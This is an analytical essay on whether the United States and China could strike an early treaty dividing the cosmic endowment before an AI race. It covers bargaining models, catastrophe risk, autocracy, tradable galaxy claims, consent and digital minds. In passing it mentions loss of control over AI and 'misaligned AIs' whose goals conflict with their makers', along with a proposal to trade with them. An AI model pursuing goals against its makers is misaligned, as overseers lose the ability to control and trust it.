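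Forethought assumes that both governments agree on the odds. Tomasik suggests disagreement about the odds as one possible reason why compromise is rarer than it ought to be. Two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid injury, but each may overrate its own strength or want the other to overrate it. Governments may do the same. But when the stakes are this lopsided, a deal can still be possible even if both sides are very overconfident. If the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 80%, each would demand 1,585 units, leaving 6,830. The deal fails only when the two demands add up to more than 10,000 units, as they would if each side were 93% sure of winning.

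The timing argument is more fragile, because a government that privately expects its odds to rise will want to wait. Governments could easily disagree about their odds, for example over access to space. The notes to the podcast episode on American launch capacity in Forethought's *ForeWord* list ways rivals might fight back, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Washington could believe it had a commanding lead while Beijing believed it could cancel that lead.

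The assumption that one side takes almost everything strengthens the case more. If the loser of a race could still expect 2,000 units and the winner 8,000, each side would value an even-odds race at 4,000 units. The surplus from a deal would drop from 9,800 to 2,000. Some deal would still be worthwhile, because cautious parties who face different risks can always gain by pooling them, as members of a mutual insurance society do. But a government would have less reason to stake its future on an untested treaty.

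Forethought also leaves out the possibility that a race ends in disaster for everyone, which makes its case weaker than it could be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models that danger with a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on expert opinion. Suppose Forethought's model included the same 15% chance, that a disaster left both sides with 1 unit, and that a deal would end the race. At even odds little would change, because the surplus was already close to its maximum. But the surplus would rise from 60% of the total to 88% when one side is a 90% favourite, and from 9% to 77% when one side is a 99% favourite. Even a government almost certain to beat its rival would therefore have a reason to make a deal, because the race could still end in disaster.

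That extra benefit comes from ending the race. If the two governments sign a sharing deal but keep racing, they face the same threat of disaster as they would without the deal, and the range of acceptable splits does not change.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also finds a difficulty when two states are nearly level, which is when Forethought's surplus from sharing is largest. Each may fear the other's first-mover advantage more than it fears ruin, in which case both race even though they expect it to end badly. Under other conditions both would prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to stop while the other gambles on winning. So the two governments with the most to gain from sharing may also find it hardest to hold off racing while they negotiate.

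A pause on its own would have little appeal in Forethought's model. Each government holds 10 units today, and an even chance of winning is worth 100, so both would rather race than stay as they are. Only a side with less than a 25% chance of winning would be better off if nobody ever built superintelligence. Sharing might therefore attract governments that would refuse a pause alone. But in this comparison, a disaster is no worse than losing, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for states that consider disaster much worse than losing.

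Racing itself can also do harm, which the model sets at zero. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that could destroy the liberal democracies a winning project was supposed to protect. It argues that these dangers follow from the same assumptions that make racing look necessary. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it finishes. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how sudden abundance changes incentives, similarly argues that a party that tries to grab most of the new resources invites opposition and war, and risks losing far more than the larger share would be worth to it.

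Adding these costs would make a deal look better than it does in Forethought's table. But they are reasons to stop the race, and two governments that feared war or loss of control could agree to restrain themselves without dividing future resources. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable once each side understands the danger. The separate reason for sharing is that each government also fears what would happen if the other won without war or loss of control.

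Finally, the model treats each country as one rational person who can make promises and keep them. Real governments contain people with different stakes in winning. A president who will leave office in three years may care little about a share his successors will collect, while the head of the AI programme may care a great deal about coming first. Tomasik mentions another obstacle, which psychologists call sacred values. When people regard something as beyond price, offering them money for it can make them less willing to compromise, and he cites Iran's nuclear programme as a modern example. They are more willing to compromise if the other side concedes something it holds sacred. A rival government that sees winning as its national destiny might therefore refuse an offer of a few billion galaxies, even if accepting would be rational in the model.

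Everything above also assumes that the winner will keep its pledge. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the March 2026 essay, called this assumption dangerous because stronger parties have often broken their word. Forethought thinks a deal need not be certain to hold, since parties may accept some risk of collapse if the terms are attractive enough.

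### Why people outside the bargain might want it

The model covers only what the two governments gain. Forethought thinks everyone else has reasons to welcome a deal too, mainly because it would stop one government from controlling the whole future.

A lone autocrat could impose narrow values everywhere, leaving people nowhere else to go. If two systems survive, people can compare them, and each is under some pressure to do better than the other. Anyone unsure which values are right also has a reason not to stake the entire future on one set. If two value systems each get half of space, a mistake in one leaves the other half untouched.

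People with different values can also trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar paradise, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies, and both would consider the result close to the best possible. People could also trade because some want planets suitable for life and others want only energy, or because some want their resources soon and others don't mind waiting. Some might accept a galaxy that aliens may already occupy, while others would give up some resources to avoid that risk. Two groups that both want to fill all of space with their own favourite thing would have much less to trade.

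Such trades need more than one owner. According to the essay, if a handful of people hold all the power, there is less chance that any of them holds the right moral view, and nobody else has anything to bargain with. The impartial argument is therefore strongest when the race is close. A deal struck at even odds could leave two great powers, while one struck when one side has a 99% chance of winning might leave that side with more than nine-tenths of everything. That would be better than one side owning everything, but power would still be very concentrated.

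Forethought connects early deals with the veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules for a society without knowing what place you will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who choose this way and maximise expected utility will pick the arrangement with the greatest total welfare, suitably weighted. Two governments that don't know which of them will win are in a slightly similar position, so the terms they agree on should reflect what losing would be like, whereas terms set after the race would depend only on who can threaten whom.

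The resemblance to a veil of ignorance is weak, as Forethought concedes, because the uncertainty is only partial. American and Chinese negotiators know which country they represent. People in every other country know that their governments won't win, and no one in the negotiations is bargaining for them.

A bargain between two powers would also leave only a small market for later trades. Forethought illustrates this with a party that sees a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. The party and its only trading partner, which doesn't care about the theory, each have 50 units whether or not it is true. They agree that the party will get the partner's 50 units if the theory is true and give the partner 6 of its own if it is false. This raises the party's expected impact from 545 to about 1,040.

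A party with only one trading partner can gain only as much as that partner has to sell. Among thousands of small owners, the same party could keep buying and multiply its impact about nine times. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a related argument by imagining a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each would rather use it for simulations of themselves than contribute alone to something everybody values, but all of them would be happier if they all agreed to contribute. The essay tentatively recommends spreading power fairly widely to make more of these bargains possible. By that standard, two owners are better than one, and a division among individuals would be better still.

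Dividing space among several owners exposes them to extortion, which a single ruler wouldn't face. An owner who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an owner who does care pays. Forethought warns that even a small risk of people carrying out such threats could cancel much of the value that trade creates, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. It recommends trying hard to prevent these threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. A treaty dividing space could ban them, but the ban would need the same enforcement as the shares.

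## The case against an early division, even if every promise were kept

Some critics would oppose a treaty dividing space between the United States and China even if both kept their word forever. Enforcement strong enough to protect each government's share would also protect whatever that government did there, and it would make any mistake in the original division very hard to undo.

### Permanent rule by an autocrat

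An even split would give the Chinese government about ten billion galaxies. Even by Ord's lowest count of the stars, a billion people around each star in those galaxies would make about 5 × 10²⁹ people, sixty billion billion times as many as are alive today. Critics of power-sharing plans fear that a single dictator could end up with arbitrary power over all of them. They object to anyone holding that kind of power, even if most of those people had lives worth living.

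Dictatorships on Earth have ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, strikes stopped the economy or a foreign country invaded. A ruler with AI soldiers, AI workers and a cure for ageing would have little to fear from death, mutiny or strikes, and a treaty that everyone kept would rule out invasion. Forethought worries that democracies could well become autocratic too once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, so the American share might have the same problem as the Chinese one.

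Advocates can reply that racing might leave an autocrat with everything. At even odds, a race gives China's government a 50% chance of ruling the whole endowment and an even split gives it half for certain, so the expected number of people under its rule is the same. The expected numbers differ when the shares don't match the odds. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, Nash's rule would give China about 21.5% of the total in Forethought's model, close to the 20% it could expect from racing. If the two governments instead divided the surplus equally, China would get 42%, roughly doubling the expected number of people under its rule. The model doesn't include this harm because it measures only what the two governments gain.

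A treaty does give the other government a chance to insist on minimum rights in the autocrat's territory, which nobody could demand of an autocrat who had already won everything. The value of that chance depends largely on whether such rights would work. Readers debated this question in July 2026 in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post announcing *AI 2040*.

One reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that a treaty might also guarantee some right to leave, which the scenario doesn't specify. This second reader admitted that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define, but argued that, either way, how beliefs spread and change over trillions of years would matter far more than who settled a galaxy first.

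The objector thought such rules were far from enough, and that fanatical settlers would waste enormous potential value even if they obeyed the rules. The defender replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas for control of the future. People used to fight constantly over religion, with each side thinking the other's victory would be horrible, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements. The objector answered that the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan was terrible for the country's women.

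The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. This protected rulers from one another, but it protected subjects only if they could get out. Under a treaty dividing space, someone born deep inside an autocrat's region might need millions of years to reach the border, and the expansion of space will eventually carry distant galaxies out of one another's reach. Two governments dividing space could ease this problem by each holding territory within the same groups of galaxies, but a ruler who controls what people learn may still keep them from wanting to leave.

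The defender also expected dogmatic settlers to change their minds within a few thousand years. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to their beliefs. The defender doubted that many would think of it, and suggested a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. Dai replied that at least one of the billions of believers was bound to try as soon as it became possible, and that others would follow to show their devotion. Dai's point is more convincing, and the problem would be worse under an autocrat, who could give the instruction for everyone.

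Rules of this kind also need local enforcement. If defence is easier than attack in space, neighbours may be unable to stop an atrocity they know about, which is one reason Forethought proposes sending an AI guard with every probe. The guard would have to audit how the colony used its computers and perhaps watch every large industrial site. A dictator would therefore have to accept permanent inspection by a guard more powerful than his own army.

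The rules would be hard to write. Enforcing too many could block moral progress for good, while enforcing too few would let a cruel ruler find ways around them. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a vote of everyone alive, but a ruler who controlled half the ballots could block any new prohibition. The Space Governance Supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that superintelligent AI may have to help define slavery and torture. Governments that signed early would be agreeing to a ban before anyone knew exactly what it covered.

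### Tradable claims and length of life

Plan A lets people sell their claims on space, so whoever is rich when AGI arrives could buy other people's galaxies. *If stars were given out today* compares about 2 × 10²¹ stars with the world's roughly $450 trillion of wealth, or 4.4 million stars per dollar. At that rate, a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would cost about $22,500, and a billionaire could buy 44,000 of them.

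*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the LessWrong post that criticised tradable claims, argues that a larger share would keep extending its owner's life, even though nobody has much use for a thousandth mansion. Thinking uses up energy, and each owner has a limited supply. Someone with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could live about a thousand times as long. On this view, that difference in lifespan would result from how much money people happened to have in the decade when AGI arrived.

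The poor in this scenario would still live for an extremely long time. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all the light a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime, if it could be stored, would power one brain for about 10³⁵ years. A large galaxy has around a hundred billion stars. Having a thousand times more is a thousand times better only for someone whose values are linear in resources. The critic accepts all this and would count humanity lucky to get Plan A's future, but sees no reason to make the inequality permanent when different rules could avoid it.

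General wealth may not end deadly poverty either. The post points out that people in rich countries no longer starve in large numbers, but some still die because they ration their medicine or have nowhere to live. One commenter expected the gap between rich and poor to widen, because the rich can use their wealth to take more, for example by paying for favourable laws.

The standard warning is Russia's voucher scheme, in which most people sold cheaply to insiders. Many needed cash because prices rose more than twentyfold in 1992, the year the scheme began. Forethought notes that most people were also unfamiliar with share markets.

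Plan A's dividend would meet the need for cash, but hardly anyone today could say what a galaxy is worth. The Russian case also shows the limits of rules about selling, because a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped the rigged auctions of 1995, which produced some of the largest fortunes. In those auctions, the government pledged shares in oil and metals companies to well-connected banks in return for loans that it never repaid.

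The critic's proposed ban on selling or transferring shares has precedents besides Social Security. Many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody can lawfully sell themselves into slavery. The critic doubts the resources would lie unused, since an owner could at least have machines mine them and send the output home.

Such a ban would block good trades as well as bad ones. Forethought describes two people, Annie and Bob, who will each own 100 units of resources if the total turns out to be large and 10 if it turns out to be small, with even odds. Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, while Bob has diminishing returns. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she will give him 8 if it is small. The trade raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66, and it raises the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his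 gamble from 31.6 units to 35.5. Both are better off by their own standards, but if the total is large, Annie will own 130 units and Bob 70. So even a fair trade between people who understand it can create the inequality that the critic wants to prevent.

The critic's other remedy is to leave most of space for later rounds of allocation, which would let people correct one round's mistakes in the next. A commenter objected that anyone could gain a bigger share by cloning themselves or quickly raising children to share their aims. The critic replied that all of a person's clones should count as one owner, and that forcing values on children would violate their human rights. It is less clear how a government would treat the children, who would be separate people even if their parents had shaped their values.

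Later rounds might also be more generous. Another commenter argued that people now defend inequality because it rewards hard work or keeps markets running, and because many hope to get rich themselves. None of these reasons would matter much once AI did the work. This is an argument for dividing little now, while they still persuade voters.

### Deciding too soon

Forethought is more concerned about people who later see that they reasoned badly, even given what they knew at the time, than about people who made a sound decision and lost money, such as by insuring a house that never burned down. Someone might sell their claim to a galaxy because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and afterwards think of many things they could have done with it. They may also be unable to earn it back, because AI will do the work that people now do for pay. Societies already stop children from marrying,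 borrowing money or getting tattoos because they suspect that children don't fully appreciate what they would be giving up. Nearly everyone may be just as unable to appreciate what they would give up by selling a galaxy.

The first of Forethought's guardrails, a test of understanding, would be hard to design because people would disagree about how strict it should be, as they already do over euthanasia and organ donation. A strict test would also favour educated people with good advisers.

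A second guardrail would let an impartial judge cancel a deal afterwards. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, or with grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought would widen the grounds to cover cases where someone seriously misjudged a deal given what anyone could have known at the time. It hopes that a wiser society, with AI to help its judges, could tell real misjudgement from disappointment at losing. If judges couldn't, losers would routinely escape their obligations, and nobody would want to insure anyone. The most reckless people are the least likely to write a cancellation clause into their contracts, so Forethought considers making such clauses compulsory.

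Caps depend less on anyone's judgement. Under a 10% cap, the most anyone could lose is a tenth of their claim. Society could also cap how much any one person may own, which would address inequality directly. And it could restrict early deals to questions of ownership, so that nobody commits now to how a galaxy will be used. Forethought admits that none of these safeguards is completely reliable and that some would block deals that ought to happen, but it is confident that allowing some deals with safeguards is much better than allowing none.

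Most of the guardrails suit individuals because courts can enforce them, but no court has that power over the United States and China. If their treaty let either government withdraw on the ground that signing had been unwise, the winner of the race would be tempted to reach that conclusion as soon as it won.

A cap could work between governments, though. Suppose each guarantees the other a tenth of the endowment and leaves the rest for later talks. In Forethought's logarithmic model, if each side were equally likely to win, this deal would be worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units out of 10,000, even if the talks failed and the winner took everything else. Racing without a deal is worth 100 units, and an even split 5,000. Much of the benefit comes from making sure neither side loses everything, so the governments could leave four-fifths of space undecided until people know more.

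A minimum guarantee of this kind would also fit better with the rest of Forethought's advice. Its suggestions for keeping humanity's options open include delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and a complete division of the universe before the intelligence explosion would do neither.

Expiry dates are the other safeguard available to governments. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members reauthorise them, and gives the example of Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's first agreements were temporary, which helped to bring other countries in. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that.

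If an early deal is temporary, one side might become militarily unstoppable in an intelligence explosion before the terms are renegotiated, which no member of Intelsat could have done. Forethought warns that the new terms would then reflect that side's greater power. The weaker side would lose much of what made the early deal worth signing. It might be better to make each side's minimum share permanent and let only the other terms expire.

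### Whose consent counts

If everyone alive owned an equal share of the endowment, a treaty between the United States and China would leave out the owners of about four-fifths of it. A deal among a few AI companies would leave out nearly everyone, including most citizens of the companies' own countries. This is an objection to Forethought's basic case for early deals, which is that they improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else.

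Whether the treaty hurts the outsiders depends on what would happen without it. If one power would otherwise win outright, other countries would probably get nothing either way, and many might prefer two dominant powers to one. But they could lose the influence they have now. While the United States and China compete, each needs allies and suppliers, such as the Netherlands, which builds the machines that make the most advanced chips. Once the two powers have settled, they have less reason to offer such countries anything. They could decide other countries' futures without consulting them, as Spain and Portugal did in 1494 when they divided the non-Christian world between them.

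Forethought suggests that several countries could develop AGI together, or that democracies other than the United States could expand their role in the chip supply chain. Either would give more governments a say, provided they acted before the two powers reached a settlement.

Plan A includes other countries only as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In the AI Futures Project's version of the rules, whether an AI training method is acceptable depends on whether a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally consider it unsafe. One critic replied that an agreement between peers is supposed to limit the use of brute force, and that countries would hesitate to sign one that merely made its use better informed. The obvious defence of weighted votes, that powerful governments would ignore a body that regularly outvoted them, explains why weak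 countries would comply but not why they would have consented.

A government may also sign a deal without its people's consent. A reader of *AI 2040* complained that the scenario treats the American president, Congress and AI companies as separate actors but lumps China's leaders together with its citizens. The leaders might refuse a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich if it also reduced the leaders' power over them. Another reader answered that the leaders would sign to avoid losing the race, because they could lose their power or their lives if they lost it. If that is right, a deal is more likely, but its terms will reflect the leaders' fears, and no one will have consulted the citizens.

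Nearly all the people who could ever live in the cosmic endowment have not been born, and no procedure can consult them. This is a reason to prefer treaties that later generations can amend, but not a reason to prefer a race, which wouldn't consult them either. Releasing resources in stages would help keep treaties amendable, as would guards whose code people can change.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people with experiences and interests of their own, raise a harder problem. If the treaty gave each of them an equal share, whoever could run the most copies would get the most galaxies, which would create a new kind of race between the two powers. If it gave them nothing, most of the inhabitants of space might live as the property of a few billion humans and their heirs. Forethought lists working out what rights AIs should have, if any, as a task for the future, and a treaty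 signed before that work was done would settle the question by default.

*AI 2040* recommends being ready to trade with misaligned AIs, those whose goals conflict with their makers'. A reader asked why the scenario offered nothing comparable to well-behaved AIs. One of its authors replied that people should reward those too, and that how to do it needs further research. The reader's concern applies to bargains made to prevent conflict in general, because they reward whoever could cause trouble. Neither a cooperative AI nor a small country without chips can make that threat.

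## Whether the size of the resources makes compromise cheap

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, but whether that abundance makes rivals willing to compromise depends on how they value resources. Forethought's model assumes that governments value resources logarithmically, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of an even chance of 10,000. Governments that value resources differently may hold out for a quarter or half of everything, and a larger universe would not reduce the share they demand.

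### The smallest share a party would accept

Suppose a party has an even chance of winning a race, and gets R units of resources if it wins and 1 unit if it loses. Its certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount whose utility equals the average of the utilities of winning and losing. Dividing that amount by R gives the smallest share it would accept instead of racing.

- With logarithmic utility, the average is half the logarithm of R, which equals the logarithm of √R. The party accepts √R units, a share of 1/√R.
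- With square-root utility, the average is (√R + 1)/2. Squaring it gives slightly more than R/4, so the party wants about a quarter.
- With linear values, the average is (R + 1)/2, so the party wants about half.
- With a utility of −1/r, where r is the party's resources, one unit has a utility of −1 and two units have −½. More resources bring the figure closer to 0 but never past it. The average of winning and losing is close to −½, so about two units are enough.

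| How the party values resources | Smallest acceptable share of 10,000 units | Smallest acceptable share of a trillion units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 25.5% | 25% |
| Logarithmic | 1% (100 units) | One millionth (1 million units) |
| Bounded (−1/r) | 0.02% (2 units) | Two trillionths (2 units) |

Raising the prize to a trillion units makes the share needed to satisfy the logarithmic party 10,000 times smaller but does not change the share needed for the linear party. The parties differ in how much worse defeat seems to them as the prize grows. A party with square-root utility already finds getting 1 unit instead of 10,000 nearly as bad as getting nothing, so a bigger prize can't make defeat seem much worse. For a party with logarithmic utility, each further tenfold gap between winner and loser is as bad as the last, so it will give up more and more to avoid losing.

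In the family of utility functions that economists most often use, logarithmic utility separates two kinds of demand. Under logarithmic utility, doubling a party's holdings halves the value of its next unit. If doubling cuts that value by less than half, the party insists on a fixed fraction of the total, however large the total becomes. If doubling cuts it by more than half, a fixed number of units is enough. Demands are modest close to the logarithmic case on either side. A party would settle for about a thousandth of a very large total if doubling cut the value of its next unit by 46%, and for about a thousand units if doubling cut it by 53%.

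A deal also needs the parties' combined demands to fit within the total. Two parties with square-root utility demand a quarter each, which leaves half to bargain over. Two with linear utility together demand everything, so they gain nothing from a deal, however large the total is, unless it also prevents a war or some other disaster. Forethought uses square-root utility in another example, where two parties each have an even chance of holding 100 units or 25. Pooling guarantees each 62.5 units, but each would have settled for 56.25. The surplus is only a tenth of the total, partly because the unlucky party would still keep 25 units without a deal.

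Surveys give the logarithmic assumption some support. Across many countries, people's ratings of their own lives rise by roughly the same amount each time their income doubles. But incomes in those surveys differ by a factor of perhaps a thousand, while a country that captured all the Sun's light would have two billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth. The surveys also record how people feel about their income, which may be a poor guide to what a government would risk.

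### Comfort and a little generosity

The argument that vast resources make compromise easier is strongest when people want resources for their own comfort. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think that most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing returns to wealth, though they offer no data for this. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. That would require world output to grow 50 to 75 times, or by about six doublings.

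The Sun alone could supply enough energy for that level of comfort. An equal share of its output would give each of the eight billion people alive thousands of times as much power as all of humanity uses now. Distant space would therefore add little for people who want a safe and pleasant life, unless they hoped to live for as long as their energy lasted.

Abundance also makes it easier to be kind to others. Bostrom and colleagues describe a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. They argue that the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10% might then matter little, but the difference between giving 0.1% and giving nothing would be enormous. They make the same point about a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. As the economy grows, even this slight concern will eventually lead the planner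 to discourage factory farming.

If this reasoning carries over to a race, the winner could make the loser rich while giving up almost nothing. By Ord's count, 0.1% of the reachable galaxies is 20 million galaxies. But a winner that doesn't care about the loser at all would give nothing, however rich it became.

Rich people and rich states have a mixed record of giving. Forethought notes in *Convergence and Compromise* that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Bostrom and colleagues put the rate for the ten richest Americans at about 10%. Rich countries' foreign aid fell from about half of 1% of their national income in the early 1960s to about a third of 1% in 2024, although they had become much richer.

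These figures suggest that wealth does not make people or governments proportionally more generous, though nearly all give something. They are weaker evidence of what a government would promise before a race in exchange for the same promise from its rival, because such a promise serves as insurance against losing rather than as a gift.

### Safety depends on the ratio

A government may care more about how its resources compare with its rival's than about how much it has. In Forethought's model, the United States and China each hold 10 units today, and each would accept a guaranteed 100. If China took that offer, it would have ten times as much as it has now, but the United States would have 9,900 units, 99 times as much as China. China would go from being the United States' equal to being unable to defend itself against it, and a government that worried about invasion would probably not consider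 that a gain.

Suppose each government's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between its resources and its rival's. Winning 10,000 to 1 then gives a utility of 4, and losing gives −4. A race at even odds has an expected utility of 0, the same as an even split. Any other division makes one government better off and the other worse off by the same amount, so an even split is the only division both would accept, and neither would prefer it to racing.

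If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, the only acceptable division would be 251 to 1 in its favour. Raising the prize to a trillion units would shift that division further against the weaker side, to about 16 million to 1. In Forethought's model, by contrast, the same two governments could agree on any American share between 16% and 99.9%.

A government that only wants to be safe is easier to compromise with. If two rival governments each feel secure with at least a quarter of the total resources, both can be secure under any division from 25:75 to 75:25. But if attacking is much easier than defending, each may feel secure only when it is the stronger of the two, and no division gives both of them that. From 1889, for example, Britain's declared policy was to keep a navy as strong as the next two largest combined. Britain and Germany could not both have followed that policy at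 the same time, however many ships they built.

Plan A needs monitored growth zones even though, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". The two governments have to watch their relative position however rich they both become, which is why near space matters more than galaxies.

The loser's fears may also have little to do with its share. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who develops scenarios of a world with superhuman AI, said that democracies avoid coups because parties tend to follow the rules when they expect to do better that way. They expect this partly because the losers of an election don't expect to be "horribly mistreated". A government that lost an AI race would want a similar assurance.

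Forethought includes such an assurance in its suggestion that China might let the United States manage the intelligence explosion alone. The United States would promise to protect Chinese sovereignty as well as share benefits, and Chinese leaders would weigh that against the danger that a victorious America would dismantle the Communist Party. Respecting another country's borders uses almost no resources, so a winner could keep this promise while giving up very little, though one that wanted the other regime gone would be giving up a great deal.

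Ordinary people probably have diminishing returns to power too. Bostrom and colleagues say that most would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. That sounds right for most people, but it may be less true of those who have spent decades rising to the top of a government or a company, and they are the ones who would sign the pledge.

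### Coming first

Status raises a similar difficulty, since only one party can come first, however large the universe is. In 1966 the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA, largely to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union did. Receiving half of the Moon would have done little to compensate the country that came second. President Kennedy suggested a way to share the honour when he proposed to the United Nations in September 1963 that the two countries go together, but nothing came of it.

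Forethought thinks this kind of rivalry could continue in space, with people wanting more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman gave a reason to expect such rivalries to last. He said technological change will slow once civilisation nears the limits of physics, but fashion can keep changing because people want a new style only while few others have it.

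Pride can also make a small share insulting. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players often reject offers of a fifth of the money or less, whereas Forethought assumes in its model that governments would accept a hundredth.

People seem less likely to reject unequal offers when the sums are larger. When economists ran the game in poor Indian villages for amounts worth many months of wages, players rejected very few offers, even quite unequal ones. This gives some support to the idea that a vast prize would soften national pride. But the villagers were deciding only for themselves, and they had no reason to fear the other player afterwards. A president who accepted 1% of the universe would have to justify to voters or colleagues why a rival should get the other 99%.

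Rivals can share status to some extent, because people compete in many rankings at once. One country could be the first to settle another star while its rival leads in medicine or music. This helps only if the two sides come to care about different rankings, but governments that describe AI as a race are competing in the same one.

### When more is always better

Some ideologies can be satisfied with a limited territory and others can't. In the 1920s Stalin argued that the Soviet Union could build socialism in one country, while Trotsky held that the revolution had to spread. A government with the first outlook could be content with a modest part of space, free from interference. A government that wants its system to prevail everywhere sees each region outside its control as a failure, so more galaxies mean more possible failures.

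Moral views that value every additional life equally are the clearest case of linear values. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the cosmic endowment could support roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ minds running on computers. On such a view, giving away 1% to end a dispute means giving up 10³³ biological lives. That may still be worth doing, but anyone who holds the view would consider it a large loss.

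Few people hold views like that today, and hardly any government acts on them. The trouble is that a very weak linear preference can take over as the prize grows. Suppose a party has logarithmic utility but also values resources for their own sake, so faintly that a billion extra units add only as much utility as a single tenfold increase normally does. Its smallest acceptable share at even odds then changes as follows:

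| Total at stake | Purely logarithmic party | Party with a faint linear preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 1% | 1% |
| 1 billion units | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion units | 0.001% | 10% |
| 100 billion units | 0.0003% | 45% |
| 1 trillion units | 0.0001% | 49% |

At first, this party becomes easier to satisfy as the resources grow. Past a billion units, its ordinary wants are so well met that its faint preference determines what it will accept, and it ends up demanding nearly half. The real endowment is far beyond that point, since the Sun alone gives off tens of trillions of times the power that humanity now uses.

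Once people's other wants are met, they spend what is left on whatever they still want more of. Forethought expects most of the resources of space to go to the preferences that are hardest to satisfy, if people decide deliberately how to use them. Those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or a second thousand copies of themselves as much as the first. Others might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves.

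Forethought also suggests that linear values could become more common because people who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers may be more likely to adopt them. It does not estimate how large either effect is. If both are strong, the size of the resources would make compromise a small sacrifice only until people become rich or reflect carefully on what they want.

Forethought points out that people who negotiated now could get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, such as comfort and health. If they negotiated after becoming enormously rich, they would already have those goods, and only their linear wishes would be left to argue about. An early deal would therefore be easier to reach, but the parties might regret it, because each could later want the galaxies it had given away.

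### Near space for one side, distant galaxies for the other

Linear values are a serious obstacle when both sides hold them, but they can help when only one side does. In Forethought's earlier example, the majority want a familiar paradise and a few want as much happiness as possible. Suppose the two groups race for control of all 20 billion galaxies, and each has a 50% chance of getting what it wants and a 50% chance of getting nothing. If they instead split every region in half, the happiness group is certain to get half of what it wants, which is no better for it than racing.

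If the majority takes only the Milky Way, it gets everything it cares about. The happiness group gives up that one galaxy and gets 99.999999995% of what it cares about, nearly twice what it could expect from the race.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a similar bargain between humans and digital minds that could turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. It compares giving everything to one side with giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would consider the compromise about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. The paper suggests that for ordinary human purposes, the compromise might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything. By Ord's count, the human share would be two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people alive. The 90% is a guess, but the deal would still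 be attractive to both sides if the true figure were far lower.

Distance makes this sort of trade more natural, because far-off regions would be hard to exploit for the benefit of anyone back home. Shulman suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people might keep many different ways of life in the solar system and perhaps the Milky Way, while using those distant regions for one thing they thought very good, such as creating extremely happy people. He called this "very out on a limb speculation".

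The side that wanted distant galaxies would still need some help from the side that held the solar system, because the probes have to launch from here. The help needed could be small. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, six hours of the Sun's output would launch the lightest probes to every galaxy in range. Forethought suggests that any new space treaty or law could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. This would stop either side from taking the distant galaxies before the two had agreed on a trade.

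Resources are truly scarce only if the parties want a share close to Earth. *If the stars were given out today* calculates that if the Milky Way's stars were divided in proportion to wealth, a person would get one star for about every $4,500 they own. An equal division would give each person about 12. That is ample for a family but small for a nation, so two governments that both wanted the Milky Way would have reason to fight over it.

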